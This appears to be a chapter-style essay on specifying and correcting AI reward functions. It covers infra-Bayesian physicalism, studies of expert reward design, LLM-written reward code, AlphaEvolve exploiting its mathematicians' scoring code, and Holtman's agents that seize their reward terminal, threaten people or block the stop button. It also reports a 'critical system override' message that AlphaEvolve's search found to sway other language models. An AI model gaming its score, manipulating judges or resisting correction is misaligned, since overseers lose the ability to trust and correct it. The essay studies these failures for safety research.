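People often want results that outlast the agent. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by stepping in front of a bullet. The theory assumes that the agent acts and observes forever, so it has no obvious way to represent the robot's destruction.

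One option is to give a destroyed agent a special blank observation at every later step. All futures in which the robot is destroyed are then the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. Suppose a future in which the person lives is worth 1, one in which the person dies is worth 0, and the fixed reward for the robot's destruction is 0.5. If the person has a 30 per cent chance of surviving without help, the robot will step in front of the bullet, since 0.5 is more than 0.3. But it would do so even if this couldn't save the person. With a fixed reward of 0.2, it would stand aside even if its sacrifice were certain to save the person. Similarly, an agent that expects engineers to switch it off for good on Friday would have no reason to lock the diamond box on Thursday.

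Another option is to treat the destroyed agent as if it could still see the world but not affect it. An agent that watches a room through a camera might predict how the video would continue after its own shutdown, and value the person's survival in that predicted video. Kosoy considers this too fragile to rely on.

The engineer could instead allow many "dead" states that all produce the blank observation but have different rewards. The robot's reward could then depend on whether the person survives, but the problem with the sealed box returns, because no experiment by the agent could distinguish these states. Kosoy prefers to add an adviser who knows which irreversible actions are worth taking. Rewards after the agent's destruction could then be arbitrary, while rewards before it would still depend on instrumental states. Kosoy thought a guarantee for this arrangement was plausible but had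 not proved one.

### From experiments to computations

Instrumental states depend on what a particular agent can do and observe, which makes it hard to give a person and a robot the same goal. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, remove this dependence by attaching value to the computations the universe carries out. Each hypothesis can describe the physical world in its own terms, but it must specify how physical events relate to the outputs of programs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the world is running.

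Roughly, the world runs a program if what happens in it depends on the program's output. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if a program's output is 0 and with probability 0.2 if the output is 1. If an agent has no idea what the output is, the transform gives a probability of at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 that the world is running the program.

To define a diamond maximiser, the programmer chooses a theory of physics in which diamond has a clear meaning, such as a simplified quantum mechanics with atoms and bonds. A history containing diamond counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it in that theory. The agent's own physics can be quite different. Kosoy and Appel work out a similar construction in detail for the Game of Life, a simple grid world with fixed rules, but they leave open how to handle a theory that involves chance.

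They also considered giving each hypothesis a map from its physical states to the terms of the goal, like the map ι in Kosoy's review of *The Pointers Problem*. They rejected this because it makes some absurd hypotheses too simple. Once a hypothesis contains a map that identifies paperclips, for example, it takes little extra description to add that a constant of nature doubles when all the paperclips are red.

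The computational approach would help with AIXI-atomic's problem, in which the laboratory's stones became patterns in a giant computer and no longer counted as diamond. But it also appears to count a detailed simulation of diamond on an ordinary computer. An agent might then fill a data centre with simulated diamond and leave the box empty.

In the 2021 version, running more computations can also never make things worse, an odd consequence called the monotonicity principle. The destruction of everything is therefore the worst possible outcome. This does little harm if the goal depends only on the amount of diamond, but many people can imagine worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggested several explanations, including a flaw in the theory. A later version, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, drops the principle but still attaches value to the computations the universe runs.

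*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* revisits the rough model and maps from Kosoy's review, now called "hidden rewards". Kosoy wants the rough model to be "undogmatic", meaning compatible with anything the agent might observe. This would avoid AIXI-atomic's mistake of ruling out the real world in advance, and Kosoy has since described a way to construct many such models. Hidden rewards are easier to specify than experiments, but some are impossible to learn, like the reward for the sealed box. Kosoy therefore asks which hidden rewards an experiment could estimate. For those, a mineralogist could describe the goal in familiar terms, and the agent could check how well it was doing.

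## Correcting the reward function by trial

Whether an engineer specifies the goal by an experiment, a probe or a sentence, the first reward function will probably reward something nobody intended. Engineers usually discover this by training the agent, or letting it plan, and watching what it does. They then work out what went wrong and revise the function. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers jokingly call this process "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks.

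In symbols, the engineer is looking for the reward function R that maximises

E[ F(A(R)) ],

where A(R) is the behaviour the agent learns under R, and F is the score people give that behaviour. The agent pursues R, but people judge the result by F. The best R therefore depends partly on how the agent learns, and the loop can improve only what F measures. If people judge the diamond box by its camera image, they will end up with a reward function that produces good images.

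### Telling the faults apart

When the box comes out wrong, the definition D may count the wrong things. If D is fine, the function f may pick out something else in the agent's model. If both are fine, the agent may be too weak a planner or learner to do well. The mineralogist has to rewrite a bad definition, someone has to collect new labels or search the model again if f is wrong, and a weak agent needs more training or computing power.

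The designer can tell these faults apart by having a person operate the robot arm and produce a result that people prefer to the agent's. The designer then looks up the total reward that f gave each run and opens the box to measure D.

- If the person's run earned more reward, the reward function ranks the two runs correctly, and the agent failed to find the better plan.
- If the agent's run earned at least as much reward but contains less D, then f is reading the wrong thing in the model.
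- If the agent's run earned at least as much reward and also contains at least as much D, the definition is wrong.

In the table, D is the weight of diamond that would contain the same number of carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours.

| Run | Reward from f | Measured D | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person puts in 40 grams of diamond | 39 | 40 | None |
| Agent puts in 5 grams of diamond | 5 | 5 | Weak optimisation |
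| Agent hangs a picture in front of the camera | 45 | 0 | Wrong location in the model |
| Agent puts in a kilogram of butyl rubber | 205 | 210 | Wrong definition |

The totals must include every penalty and every time step, because the agent maximises the total. The engineer should also compute f from the model's output after the run. If the model predicted a full box and now correctly shows an empty one, the forecast was wrong, and changing the reward function won't help. Two faults can occur together, so the engineer has to repeat the test after each repair. The test works only if people can produce a better result than the agent's and recognise it as better.

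In a small simulated world, the engineer can skip the demonstration and calculate the best possible behaviour under the reward function. If that behaviour is bad, more training can't fix the problem.

### How experts design rewards

Engineers rarely run such tests. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that eight research teams all described choosing a weighted sum as the reward for their driving program and adjusting it by hand until the program drove well enough. Of the ten papers the study examined most closely, only one fully described its reward function, its discounting of later rewards, the conditions that ended a run and the length of a time step. In the journal version, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) offer eight simple sanity checks for flaws in a reward function. One is whether the function ranks a safe trip, a parked car and a crash in the same order as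 people do.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They then watched 30 experts, mostly PhD students, design rewards for a simple game in which an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this game assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

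Each expert had an hour to choose these numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best behaviour under each reward function and checked whether it did as well as the best behaviour under the game's true score. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners.

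The main cause was that experts scored each condition by how good it seemed in itself, and few considered how the rewards would add up. One expert gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under these rewards, the agent scores highest by staying at the water and drinking indefinitely, because it earns 0.3 on most steps and avoids the long walk back from the food, where it would lose 1 point per step. Rewarding an agent for every step that the diamond press is running is the same mistake.

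Many experts also fitted their reward function to one learner. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Of these, 15 had already abandoned a function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert abandoned a function that scored about 138,000 over a training run and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

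Booth and colleagues found the same problem in a larger experiment without people. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12, so how well a function worked under one setting was almost no help in predicting how well it would work under another.

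This result comes from a single game with a known true score, and the pattern could be weaker in a larger task. But it shows why it matters to distinguish a bad reward from a weak learner. An engineer who treats every failure as a fault in the reward will keep changing the reward values until this agent behaves well, and may have to start again with the next agent.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

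Training an agent is a slow way to discover that a reward function is wrong. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose checking it first against a person's ranking of recorded runs. Their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, looks at pairs of runs:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

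In the driving example, a safe trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A driver who crashes one time in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the reward function ranks this driving above staying parked, although most people would prefer to stay parked. The reward function ranks the other five of the six pairs correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

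The measure depends on which runs people rank. Suppose a mineralogist ranks a full box above a half-full one and a half-full one above an empty one. A reward based on the share of diamond in the camera image orders all three pairs the same way and gets a perfect 1. Now add a run in which the agent leaves the box empty and hangs up a picture of a full one. The mineralogist ranks this run last, but the image reward ties it with the full box. That gives P = 3, Q = 2 and X = 1, so the coefficient falls to 0.18. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting runs with very different kinds of behaviour. In the hungry-and-thirsty game, 12 well-chosen runs gave nearly the same results as 1,200.

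They tested the measure on 11 practitioners, who had to choose between pairs of reward functions for that game. Participants picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they had only the reward functions and an expert's ranking, and 93 per cent of the time when they also had the coefficient. Their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. The study is small, and the "expert" ranking came from the game's true score, so it contained no mistakes. If a mineralogist ranked runs by their video, a reward for good video would get a high coefficient. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), extends the idea from tuning reward functions to learning them.

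### The written reward as evidence

An older line of work accepts that the written reward will be wrong and changes how the agent reads it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as an observation about what the designer wants. Designers have certain test situations in mind when they write a reward function, and they choose one that works well there. The agent therefore assumes that

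P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × score),

where the score is how good the resulting behaviour in the test situation is by the intended reward, and β is how reliably the designer picks a reward function that works. The agent then works backwards to a probability for each possible intention.

Suppose an engineer writes a reward function that rewards diamond and doesn't mention the microscope. The agent initially assigns equal probability to two possibilities: that the engineer doesn't care about the microscope, and that breaking it would be as bad as losing 50 grams of diamond. The engineer could have included a 50-point penalty for breaking it, but didn't.

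If the microscope stood in the way during testing, leaving out the penalty is strong evidence that the engineer doesn't care about it. Without the penalty, the agent breaks the microscope and collects 40 grams. With the penalty, it works around the microscope and collects 30. An engineer who cares about the microscope values these results at −10 and 30, so with β = 0.1 has only a 1.8 per cent chance of leaving out the penalty. An engineer who doesn't care values them at 40 and 30, and has a 73 per cent chance of leaving it out. The agent therefore puts the chance that the engineer cares at only 2.4 per cent.

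If the microscope was in another room during testing, both reward functions would have produced the same behaviour, so the omission is not evidence for either one and the probability stays at 50 per cent. When the agent later works in a room with a microscope, it should count breaking it as an expected loss of 25 points, or more if it is cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their agents plan cautiously and reported that this helped reduce harmful side effects and the exploitation of flawed rewards.

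Two later papers changed what the designer does. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each test situation, and a program combines them into a probability distribution over the intended reward function. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a program chooses the next test situation. In an experiment with a simulated designer and six starting situations, this produced better reward functions than choosing situations at random or because they looked difficult. One useful situation, a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, looked easy, but the self-driving car crashed in it.

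The experts in Booth and colleagues' study behaved much as this theory assumes, since many of their reward functions worked only in the easier layouts. But the method can recover only intentions that the agent can represent, so an agent whose model has no variable for the microscope can't infer that someone cares about it.

### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now do much of the revising. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues presented in 2024, established the usual method. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of this method on a task where a simulated robot presses a button. A language model reads the task description and the simulator's code and writes eight reward functions. Each one trains an agent for a million steps. The best agent pressed the button 89 per cent of the time, and the worst never pressed it. Eureka keeps the best function,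 gives the language model a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and prompts it for improved versions.

Its successors vary the steps. REvolve (2025) evolves several separate populations of reward functions, and RF-Agent (2025) organises its attempts as a search tree. CARD (2025) keeps recordings of earlier runs and, before training with a new reward function, checks whether it ranks the successful runs above the failures. RDA (2026) uses a model that understands images to judge pictures of the robot at work, instead of relying on the task's official score.

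The 2026 study ran six of these methods with the same amount of training. REvolve did best on three of the four task groups and came second to RDA on the other. No other method was consistently better than the rest. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices and found only four that clearly helped, including giving the language model a summary of the feedback instead of all of it. Extra rounds helped less and less, probably because the language models mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. By trying just 24 combinations of simple choices, the researchers found two new methods that outperformed all six.

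High scores didn't always mean good behaviour. The researchers scored the trained robots using reward functions written by each task's creators, which the language models never saw. Two of the researchers also watched videos of the robots and rated how well they had done the task. Their ratings correlated with the official scores at 0.78 for simple tasks with a robot arm, but at only 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. Nine of 67 trained humanoids earned more than three quarters of the available score for walking or crawling, and all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers then wrote programs by hand that made humanoids hop backwards or rock on the spot, and these scored about as well. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

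In these cases the search worked, but F was wrong. Force and speed are also hard to see in a video, and the researchers expect a model that judges by video to have the same difficulty as people. In their study, one such model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, until people noticed and made new clips. There were only two raters, but that is enough to establish that hopping backwards isn't walking. As in the tokamak project, programmers had already named the simulator's variables, so these results show little about locating a concept.

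### How mathematicians repaired their scores

Mathematicians went through the same loop with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs and a scoring program selects the best. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems, many of which ask for an object with some extreme property, such as the tightest packing of shapes. It matched the best known answer to most of them and improved on several. Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians, writes in the blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) that AlphaEvolve was also "extremely good" at finding exploits in their scoring code.

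One problem is to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. The first scoring program accepted distances that agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same spot, so the differences between the distances were too small for the program to detect. The mathematicians then fixed the polygon's overall width at 1 and divided the error by the square of its shortest side. A shortest side of one millionth makes the error a trillion times larger, so crowding the corners together no longer improves the score. AlphaEvolve went on to find polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance from it, but none with four.

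Another problem asks how few triangles a graph (a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs) can contain, given the share of possible lines that it has. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs, and each gave one point on a chart of triangles against lines. The first score joined these points with straight segments and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area counting as better. The mathematicians already knew the correct curve, and soon noticed that AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the area under it, even though no graph can lie below that curve. The correct curve bulges upwards in places, and AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the straight segments cut off as much of the bulges as they could.

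The repair used the known facts that the correct curve never falls and that its slope never exceeds 3. The new score measures the area below a set of lines, with a horizontal line running left from each point and a line of slope 3 running right. The correct curve always lies within that area, so no choice of graphs can score better than the correct curve itself. AlphaEvolve then converged on the right answer.

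In the problem of finding the largest sofa that can be moved around a corner, the mathematicians scored each sofa by counting only the parts they could prove stayed inside the corridor at every moment. If they had checked only the moments that AlphaEvolve listed, the sofa could have passed through the wall between those moments. With this score, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the largest known sofa.

They also changed a score that was correct but hard to search with. The problem was to arrange seven long cylinders so that each touches all the others. Counting the touching pairs would have been correct, but the count doesn't change as two cylinders move closer, until they meet. A score based on the distances between the cylinders rewards each small improvement, and the search was faster and more successful with it. This change compensated for weak optimisation, as did the gently sloping rewards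 that the plasma physicists used early in training.

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert in the problem, partly because experts gave it better advice. Experts also help to find faults, as the example of the impossible area shows. A mineralogist could likewise spot a weight reading higher than the diamond box could hold.

### When the loop works

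The mathematicians could see the faults, because a polygon with its corners piled up looks wrong and an area smaller than the minimum is impossible. A bad program wasted some computing time but did no lasting harm. AlphaEvolve could not influence how they rewrote the score.

The diamond laboratory may lack all of these advantages. If the agent hangs up a picture, the fault doesn't show until somebody opens the box. If it grinds up the only diamond to test it, no revision of the reward function will bring the diamond back. And an agent that understands its situation may find that it can get more reward by influencing the people who correct it.

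One AlphaEvolve experiment hints at this last problem. The programs it wrote could question cheaper language models in a logic puzzle where some answers were unreliable. As a reader of Tao's post pointed out, the search found a message announcing a "critical system override" that required truthful answers, and it won the full prize. The language models were part of the puzzle, but if they had been the judges, the search would have been manipulating its own score.

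### Two agents with a terminal

Holtman considers how people could keep correcting an agent far more capable than they are. Its owners want it to make people happy but can't define happiness, so their first reward function counts smiling people. The agent finds that it can raise the count with drugs that make people smile. The owners then use an input terminal to send it a new function that counts only smiling people who are not on such drugs.

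But a terminal creates a new way to earn reward. Holtman compares two agents that start with a reward of 1 point per paperclip. Each can either make 10 paperclips in the next step or use its robot arms to type into the terminal a new reward function that gives 10^10000 points per step whatever happens.

The first agent, which Holtman calls factual, predicts what the terminal will contain at each future step and scores that step accordingly. If it counts a reward one step later at 90 per cent of its value, then over two steps its options are worth

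make paperclips: 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19
type the new function: 0 + 0.9 × 10^10000.

The agent types the new reward function at the terminal. As with the corrupted register, even a 1 per cent chance of success would be enough to justify trying, so if people guard the terminal, the agent has a very strong reason to fight them for it.

The second agent, called counterfactual, uses the remedy for reward-function tampering described earlier, scoring every future step with the function currently in the terminal. Typing in a new function would only reduce its output by 10 paperclips, so it makes paperclips. The agent rereads the terminal at every real time step, so when its owners send a correction, it plans by the corrected function from then on.

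The agent is indifferent only to the signal from the terminal. The terminal itself is made of metal that could be turned into paperclips, so Holtman would put it far from the factory and supply scrap nearby that is easier to get. The agent might also expect to make more paperclips by threatening people into helping, and the threats would work better if it first stopped people from reaching the emergency stop button. Because the agent plans as if new instructions will have no effect, it may predict that people will find their terminal useless and attack it. Holtman notes that this can affect the agent's actual behavior in complicated ways.

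An indifferent agent also has no reason to tell its owners about a loophole it has found, because it gains nothing from a correction. The owners have to notice the drugged smiles themselves, after some people have already taken the drugs.

### Does each patch leave another loophole?

In the smile example, once the reward function excludes drugs, the agent could use surgery or threats to make people smile, and once it excludes those, something else. The agent always looks for the highest-scoring plan that remains, so each patch sends it to the next loophole. Patching also removes only the faults that people notice. If a reward function has 20 loopholes and testing reveals half of them, the remaining 10 are the ones that the tests were bad at finding. A more capable agent may then find 9 of those after people have come to trust it.

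One argument for correcting a reward function by trial is that engineers have always worked by finding faults and repairing them. Holtman thinks that any goal people write for an agent with a world model will be somewhat inaccurate, and that no technique can provably reduce the risk to zero. Engineers should therefore aim for an acceptable level of risk by combining several safeguards with human oversight, so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster.

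The mathematicians' repairs partly support this reply, because some patches close more than one loophole. A rule against drugs removes only one way of producing false smiles, whereas the new area score for graphs removed every way of beating the correct curve, including ways AlphaEvolve hadn't tried. The sofa score gave no credit for anything the mathematicians couldn't prove. The equivalent for the diamond box would be to reward only stones that have passed a laboratory test, instead of adding a rule against pictures. Real diamonds that hadn't been tested would then earn nothing, and the reward would still depend on the test. Although mathematicians can prove that their bound holds for every graph, nobody can prove that a spectrometer will give genuine readings whatever the agent does.

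Using several safeguards has a similar limit. Three safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred would all fail only one time in a million if their failures were independent. Independence is a reasonable assumption for worn parts and careless mistakes, but an agent that searches for high-scoring plans may find one that defeats all three safeguards, such as making a fake stone good enough to fool the camera, the scales and the mineralogist.
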